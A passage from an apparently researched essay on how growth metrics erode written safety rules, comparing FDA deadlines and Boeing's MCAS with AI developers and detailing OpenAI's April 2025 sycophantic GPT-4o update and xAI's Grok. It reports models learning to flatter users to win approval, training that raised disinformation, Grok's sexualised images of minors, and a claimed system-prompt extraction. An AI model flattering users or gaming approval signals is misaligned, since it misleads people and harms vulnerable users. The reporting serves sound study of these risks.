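The results are odds ratios. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. The ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal on safety grounds, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. It was 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) for a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn or given such warnings.

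The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA's own records also lacked many. In the original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

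The correction matters more than it seems to because those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missed warnings can change the result substantially. Calculated from the rounded rates, the odds ratio for any serious problem drops from about 5.3 to about 3.4, with a rough confidence interval of 1.5 to 8. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference, but something other than haste could. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs with the most doubtful safety, and those drugs would then tend to reach the deadline and cause problems later even if nobody had rushed.

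Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the study to more years and more kinds of safety problem, compared drugs with similar ones, and again found a link. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and still contained clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a position to defend, and the question remains open.

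Carpenter and colleagues also explained why an agency might put a deadline ahead of good judgement. Everyone can see when it misses a deadline, and the resulting cut in resources is certain and quick. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear. They suggested that the harm arises in the last stage of a review, when staff should be settling the label and risk-management plan and consulting outside advisers who might object. This explanation would make sense even if the FDA's economists are right about the drugs.

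A number can influence decisions in this way even when no official penalty is attached to it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of all drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. They knew of no country that formally judged its regulators on their year-end output. The December rush was bigger in years when regulators had approved few drugs by then. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, even after the study adjusted for disease type, market size and priority status.

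Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. They couldn't observe how many patients the drugs had helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty approval could do more good than harm. It would still be odd to apply the looser standard only to drugs that came up for approval in December.

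### How Boeing's MCAS grew

Boeing first flew the 737 in the 1960s. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, the A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or fit larger engines to the old one. It chose the second option, the 737 MAX, which was quicker and cheaper. Barkett and colleagues explain that this also allowed Boeing to seek certification for the MAX as a variant of the 737, so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the MAX required that training.

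The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. In the first design, MCAS acted only when the wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was also turning hard enough to produce a strong g-force. This combination would be rare in passenger service, and MCAS could tilt the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees when it occurred.

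In 2016, test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed. Slow flight produces little g-force, so Boeing stopped requiring high g-force for MCAS to activate. The tail also had to move further at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then act again a few seconds later if the plane's angle of attack still seemed too high.

Each change solved a real problem, and Boeing assessed each one as acceptable. But without the g-force condition, MCAS depended on the angle alone, which it read from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. A single broken sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that a Boeing engineer had asked about this weakness in 2015. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, but in a 2012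 simulator session one of its test pilots had taken more than ten and had described the result as catastrophic.

The pilots didn't know MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA, the American aviation regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who handled training agreed, because they still believed the system activated only in rare manoeuvres at high speed. Mentioning a powerful new system would have made it harder for Boeing to argue that pilots needed no time in a simulator.

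Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data set off flight-control software called MCAS. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

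The FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives, so the people in the best position to object worked for the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the certification, their managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues describe how decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to rely on trust where it should have checked for itself.

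The 737 MAX has been described as a case of normalised deviance, but it fits Vaughan's theory less well than Challenger does. People at NASA learned to accept damage because flights kept returning safely, whereas MCAS grew while the aircraft was still in development and had not yet carried passengers. Rasmussen's account is closer, because many small choices each saved money or time and together moved the design towards the limits of safety. Deception may also have played a part. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

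If Boeing had proposed the final design of MCAS all at once, the FAA would hardly have approved software that one bad sensor could trigger repeatedly and that pilots had not been told about. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and normally acted only once, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

### What 33 studies can show

These failures are all famous or at least well studied, and someone looking for drift can always find a few. Sedlar and colleagues tried to be more systematic. In February 2021 they searched four databases for research on normalised deviance or normalised risk and found 147 papers. They excluded papers that were off topic, lacked detail, dealt only with the space shuttle, or concerned industries without an obvious physical danger, along with 20 whose full text they couldn't get. That left 33 papers, of which 14 were about health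 care, nine about oil, chemicals and similar industries, and the rest about railways, aviation, firefighting and other work.

The same factors recurred across the papers, including pressure to produce, badly designed procedures, leaders who tolerated shortcuts, and long periods without accidents. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 papers on health care. In one study, train drivers had gradually reinterpreted signals so that trains could move faster, and on some journeys they drove the whole way with a caution warning showing. Several papers argued that new safety equipment can make things worse, because staff trust it to catch their mistakes and drop the older checks.

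The review can show how researchers use the concept of normalised deviance, but not how common such deviance is. Its search terms were "normalization of deviance" and variants of that phrase, so nearly every paper it could find had already adopted the idea, and a study that explained an accident in some other way would not have turned up. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate the review's findings when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it covered.

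Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. One person coded all the papers, which leaves room for bias. Most of the papers had no new data and instead discussed theory or reinterpreted accident reports. The review counts 21 that relied on secondary data and a "remaining 13", which adds up to 34 rather than 33, but 21 is a majority of either total. The team also didn't grade the quality of the papers, and described its model as preliminary and untested.

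The review takes an idea from the political scientist Larry Heimann that may be the most useful one for AI developers. An organisation that handles something dangerous starts out worried about causing an accident. If few accidents happen, it worries instead about wasting money and time on unnecessary precautions. It trims them until something goes badly wrong, and then the cycle begins again. Unnecessary precautions, such as a chatbot's false refusals, are easy to notice because they annoy people every day.

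### How far the comparison stretches to AI developers

The imbalance that Carpenter and colleagues described is the clearest parallel with AI developers. When one result is quick and easy to count and the other is slow and vague, people under pressure tend to prioritize the first. That happened with waiting times at Stafford and probably with review dates at the FDA, and it could easily happen with retention at an AI developer. AI developers also share Boeing's practice of self-certification.

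The cases give less support to the idea that *commercial* metrics are to blame. The NHS and the FDA are public bodies, and the nurses with the spare wristbands weren't trying to raise revenue. Only Boeing and Ranbaxy were pursuing sales, and Ranbaxy's case was one of fraud. All the cases involve pressure to save time or money, which is common in profitable companies but also in charities with deadlines.

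Software also changes much faster than aircraft. MCAS took about four years to go from first design to final design, and the FAA had at least one formal chance to examine the whole aircraft. An AI developer can change how a chatbot behaves for all its users in a few days, and do so again the next week, so many more small changes can accumulate before anyone reviews their combined effect. This speed also makes mistakes easier to correct, since a developer can restore last week's model almost at once, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

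Hospitals and airlines learned many of their rules from earlier deaths, so dropping one should require a very good reason. AI developers wrote most of their rules within the last few years, often as guesses about harms that hadn't happened yet. Some of those guesses will have been too strict, so loosening a rule should turn out to be recalibration more often at AI developers than in aviation.

Barkett and colleagues point out that AI developers know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their models might fail. That could help, but knowing about drift doesn't prevent it. NASA had known the lessons of Challenger for 17 years when it lost the shuttle Columbia to a piece of insulating foam in 2003. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the accident NASA had downgraded the problem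 from an anomaly to a routine work item.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to see. Engineers can measure the burn on an O-ring, and investigators can recover the flight recorder after an aircraft crashes. If someone becomes more isolated after months of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation or helped the person cope with it. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, because nobody can correct a harm they can't see. They may be right, but an unseen harm may also be small or absent, and the comparison with aviation doesn't establish which.

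Carpenter and the FDA still disagreed about drug deadlines after two rounds of analysis, even though both could look up when the agency had approved each drug and which drugs later carried a warning. To run the same test on AI models, researchers would need to know when each company had planned to release a model, what testing it had cut to meet that date, and how many users came to harm afterwards. They can usually find the actual release date, but the companies keep most of the rest private, and nobody has a reliable count of the harm.

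## Why growth metrics favour looser rules

If a company changes its companion chatbot to suggest a break after two hours instead of one, it can see the effect on retention within a week. A few people who talk to the bot compulsively may start to sleep less or see less of their friends, but that could take months and the company might never hear about it.

Carpenter and colleagues described this imbalance at the FDA. Because AI developers change their products so often, even a slight bias in each decision could add up.

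### Two laws about targets

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from his wording and list distinct ways that pursuing a metric can backfire. For example, people may usually give a thumbs-up to answers that helped them. But if a developer trains a model to win thumbs-ups, the model may learn to flatter users, because flattery wins thumbs-ups too. The rating would then be a worse guide to whether an answer helped.

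The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with how people react to being measured. He argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. To raise it, police offered burglars lighter punishment for confessing to old burglaries, so admitting to more crimes could shorten a burglar's sentence. Some probably confessed to burglaries they hadn't committed.

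Both laws describe a number that stops measuring what it used to measure. Retention can cause trouble even if that never happens, because it could always correctly show which version of a chatbot users prefer and still miss serious harm to a small minority.

### What an A/B test can detect

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an A/B test needs in each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and σ² is the variance, which measures how much results differ from person to person. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The 16 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

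Suppose a company wants to know whether a change has raised retention from 50% to 50.3%. The variance is 0.25 and the difference to detect, δ, is 0.003, so the company needs about 440,000 people in each group. A popular chatbot easily has enough users for this.

Suppose the same change raises the rate of a harm that affects one user in 10,000 by 2%. The variance is about 0.0001 and δ is 0.000002, so the company needs about 400 million people in each group. If Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows* is right that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in December 2025, the two groups together would include all of them. With 440,000 people per group, the company could reliably detect the harm only if its rate rose by well over 50%.

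Even that assumes the company can count every case. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. Clinicians it asked to judge the model's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. By the rule of thumb, detecting a 2% rise in the 0.07% figure would take about 57 million people per group, and a slight change in what counts as a "possible sign" could easily hide it.

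### Forty proposed edits

Staff at a hypothetical company propose 40 small edits to its rules over a couple of years, 20 that loosen a rule and 20 that tighten one. Each loosening raises retention slightly and adds 2% to the rate of some serious harm, while each tightening does the opposite. The company approves an edit if it improves retention and doesn't set off a safety alarm. The alarm catches one harmful edit in ten.

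All 20 changes that would tighten the rules fail because they lower retention. Of the 20 that would loosen them, the alarm stops two and the other 18 pass. Each of those 18 increases harm by 2%, which compounds to a rise of about 43% (1.02^18 ≈ 1.43).

The rise in harm came entirely from how the company chose among the 40 proposals. The staff weren't biased towards loosening the rules, since adopting every proposal would have left the harm where it started. No single decision looked reckless, because each approved edit had passed a safety check and added only 2%.

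Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption changed | Edits approved | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 loosenings | +43% |
| The alarm catches half of harmful edits | 10 loosenings | +22% |
| The company also accepts half of the tightenings, despite the cost in retention | 18 loosenings, 10 tightenings | +17% |
| The company refuses any edit that would take the total rise in harm above 10% | 4 loosenings | +8% |
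| Strictness has no bearing on retention, so half of each kind improve it | 9 loosenings, 10 tightenings | −2% |

The limit on total harm works better than an alarm five times as sensitive. The fifth loosening would bring the total rise in harm to 10.4%, above the limit, so the company would have to refuse it or tighten something else first.

To enforce such a limit, the company has to measure the total, which is much easier than measuring any single step. The rule of thumb divides by the square of δ, so detecting a rise of 43% takes only about a million people per group, compared with 400 million for a rise of 2%. A company could keep a million users on the original rules and compare them with a million others after two years. Detecting a rise of 10% would take about 16 million per group, which only the largest services could manage.

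### Do the premises hold?

Real edits wouldn't all be the same size, and their effects might overlap or cancel out. But the basic argument needs only three premises:

1. Loosening a rule tends to raise the metric.
2. Tests for harm are weaker than tests of the product's success.
3. Nobody tracks the total effect of many changes.

If all three are true and a company approves changes mainly on the metric, harm will build up without anyone intending it.

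The first premise is best supported for sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and those who received them rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

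This result fits the argument, because the metric was better and the outcome was worse. But people were only stating an intention to return after a single exchange, and the experiments didn't check whether anyone did. The only alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of what they had done. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise.

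*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

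Ratings from real users mostly show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations with Claude that might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

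Ratings were well below average, however, in conversations where users had already acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had written, and often regretted it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users recognise quickly, but not harm they never notice.

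Some users do notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped chatting with an AI because it flattered them, and used it only for practical tasks. Other protections don't seem to make a product less popular. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers produced with and without them.

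The first premise probably holds for rules that many people find annoying or unflattering. It is much less plausible for a rule against helping to build biological weapons, because hardly any users want that help. Commercial pressure on such rules would have to come from something else, such as release delays caused by safety testing.

The second premise holds for A/B tests, but companies can also write difficult test conversations, so that rare failures become common enough to count. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. One version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 77% of the time, and the next did so 91% of the time. About 100 conversations per model would be enough to detect a difference that large.

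These tests still miss small increases in the failure rate, such as a rise from 9% to 9.2%. The failure rates also don't show how often ordinary users get a bad answer. Staff have to think of a danger before they can test for it, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update.

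Outsiders know least about the third premise, because they rarely see how a company approves changes. OpenAI did say that the changes in the April update had "looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the problem when combined. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models, which should make gradual decline easier to notice. But it warned that it would change its measuring tools and that later results might not be comparable with earlier ones, and a company can't enforce a limit on total harm without comparable measurements.

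Even a company that tracks the total may not know why it changed. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. New models might have contributed, but users might also have become more open about their problems, or different people might have started leaving ratings.

### Three routes from a metric to a model

A metric can influence the reward signal, the launch decision or the wording of a rule, and only the last requires anyone to edit a policy.

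In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win a simulated audience's approval with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and another AI model playing 20 different people chose between them. Training reinforced the version that most of the 20 preferred. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

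Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The largest increase was in social media posts written by Qwen, one of the two models. After the second kind of training, Qwen won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. This happened even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

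Success and harm didn't always rise together, however. Llama, the other model, became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With the simpler training, Qwen made more false claims about products, but its sales barely rose. The audience was also artificial, although real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Commercial training mixes users' approval with other signals, which may dilute its effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement. Users seem to like answers that do this, but choosing the answers the model scored highest made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common.

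When deciding what to launch, managers choose between finished versions of a model, as the imaginary company chose between edits. Competition can affect which results they look for. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as Google caught up, according to Quartz's summary of a Wall Street Journal report on an internal memo. One aim was to let ChatGPT answer a wider range of questions, which could remove useful refusals as well as pointless ones.

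The third route is a change in the wording of the rules, including internal rules the public never sees. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes such a change at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Two people told the reporters that Musk had championed "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed content, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that protocol had changed, according to two people, and one who worked on the image generator said they were told that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine.

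These are allegations, many of them from former employees, and xAI didn't respond to the Post's questions. The Post also obtained and verified instructions from Grok's website for its AI companions. One instruction was to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", which makes the written rule practically the same as the growth target.

xAI's public rules, meanwhile, still prohibited the sexualisation of children. When Grok posted sexualised images of minors around the new year, it apparently broke them, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported.

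### When caution pays

Metrics can also improve rules. The company that refused every question about painkiller doses might never have reviewed its rule if users hadn't complained or left. A company that ignored such complaints would keep many rules that protect nobody.

Caution can also be profitable. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, so it may pay more for a model that behaves predictably. Lawsuits and bad publicity give some harms a measurable financial cost. These incentives are probably strongest for developers that earn most of their money from businesses, though business customers also complain about needless refusals.

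The Grok affair shows both kinds of incentive. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period, according to The New York Times (2026). Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, although publicity about the scandal may explain some of that. But regulators in California, Britain and the European Union then opened investigations. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January and later banned requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored such requests on X, though Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make the images in the separate Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

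Outside pressure had some effect within weeks, whereas safety teams at X say they had repeatedly warned managers without success. But the images were on a public website where anyone could count them, and many of the victims knew what had happened to them. Someone who falls out with a friend after a chatbot sides with them is unlikely to sue or call a journalist, and may well give the conversation a thumbs-up. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and they are probably right about harms of that kind.

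## The April 2025 ChatGPT update, when user metrics outweighed a written rule

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, and some staff thought something was wrong with the update, but test results showed that users liked it.

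OpenAI published a detailed account of the update on 2 May, a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is the other detailed account. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the launch.

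### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed ChatGPT's memory and used newer training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

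Invented numbers can show how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, the thumbs-up data favours the flattering answer by 0.4 points, and another change favours it by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training pushes the model towards it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves more generally that stronger training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring ones.

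Researchers had known about this risk for years. In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a model trained to score well with a preference model became more likely to tailor its feedback and factual answers to the user's views. A third kind of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake, showed no clear trend.

Some OpenAI staff had also warned that relying too much on users' choices between answers could make the model unsafe, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Jonathan Low reposted. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected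 on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick one. Engineers kept using the method for later updates despite the warnings. One person who worked on the model said it had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

These claims come from unnamed people, and OpenAI doesn't mention this history in its account of the April update. If the claims are true, the thumbs-up signal added to an existing pressure.

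### How HH won

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them. A version that staff came to call HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When Turley began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

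OpenAI reported that HH's results on fixed sets of test questions "generally looked good" and that users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests also track usage patterns, but it didn't disclose that HH had made users more likely to return each day.

The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

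OpenAI gives a milder account. It says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if what people wrote on Slack never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can more easily dismiss vague unease than a warning that the model breaks a written rule.

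OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a version with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched HH because users had responded well, and a week later it called this "the wrong call". Like Roger Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern they couldn't quantify, while their colleagues had figures. Neither account identifies who made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials from American regulators and the Justice Department, lists this as an unanswered question.

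### Back to a version that also flattered

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

The old system prompt may have contributed to the problem. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and Fortune (2025) quoted an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts influence a model less than training does.

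OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March. But Altman had just posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an even older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GG also looked moderate compared with HH. A standard can slip even when a company corrects a mistake, because people compare the correction with the mistake rather than with the original rule.

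The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably wasn't involved in most of them. The cases also don't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway, which OpenAI says remains uncertain.

### The rule that didn't change

The Model Spec in force at the launch, published on 11 April (OpenAI, 2025), has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and praising it without mentioning the error counts as a violation.

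The rule was at least two months old, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules in the February version. Georgetown Law quoted the rule's main paragraphs at the end of July, and the wording was the same as in April. OpenAI therefore didn't loosen the text to accommodate HH. Its practice changed anyway, because no test that could block a launch enforced the rule.

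OpenAI had tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The staff who did the "vibe checks" knew the Model Spec well, but they had no veto. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The rule against sycophancy is also a "user-level" default, which only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI said in March 2026 that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A thumbs-up isn't an explicit instruction to flatter, but for the April 2025 update the company trained on many thumbs-up ratings and produced a model that flattered users whether or not they had asked for it.

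HH meets the test for erosion because it lowered protection and the only evidence in its favour was that people liked it. The same kind of evidence could have justified an even more flattering model that people liked even better.

### What OpenAI promised to repair

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
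- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its other tests and A/B experiments;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them.

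The best evidence of a repair came a week later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI had begun to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal, so training now penalised what the rule prohibited. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but a small change in how it defined sycophancy probably wouldn't explain a fall that large. However, the same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

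The broader test of the Model Spec took almost eleven months. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses or other specific points. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Instant, the quick version of GPT-5, complied 82% of the time. The prompts are simple, GPT-5 grades the responses, and breaking an important rule counts no more than breaking a trivial one. OpenAI also judged the older models against a newer Model Spec, which explains some of the improvement.

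OpenAI then repeated one of its mistakes. In its May account, it had said that it researched emotional reliance but didn't check for it before launch. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it still had no launch test for this, or for psychosis and mania, when it released the 15 August version of GPT-5. Only after the release did it run new tests on that version, in which 50.7% of the answers on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on mental health were acceptable, compared with 97.6% and 92.6% for the 3 October version. The tests deliberately focused on cases that earlier models had handled badly, so ordinary users would have had far fewer bad answers.

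The promise to block launches on qualitative warnings is the most important and the hardest to check. Showing that OpenAI keeps it would require a case in which the metrics looked good, testers were uneasy, and the company held the model back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it did so because of poor results in alignment tests, which are measurements rather than qualitative warnings. In December 2025, according to Schechner and colleagues, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which might or might not have involved safety, so overruling them didn't clearly break the promise.

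### Code Orange

When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, many users disliked its colder tone, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had written of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared another Code Orange that spring over sycophancy.

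The goal doesn't show that OpenAI loosened anything, and outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises. OpenAI reported that poor responses in mental health emergencies had fallen by more than 25%.

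However, the Stanford team found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT lab found that it responded less well to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses mainly affect heavy users. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness might lead people to use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes. OpenAI could also meet a target for daily users by attracting people who ask one question a day, since the target counts people rather than hours.

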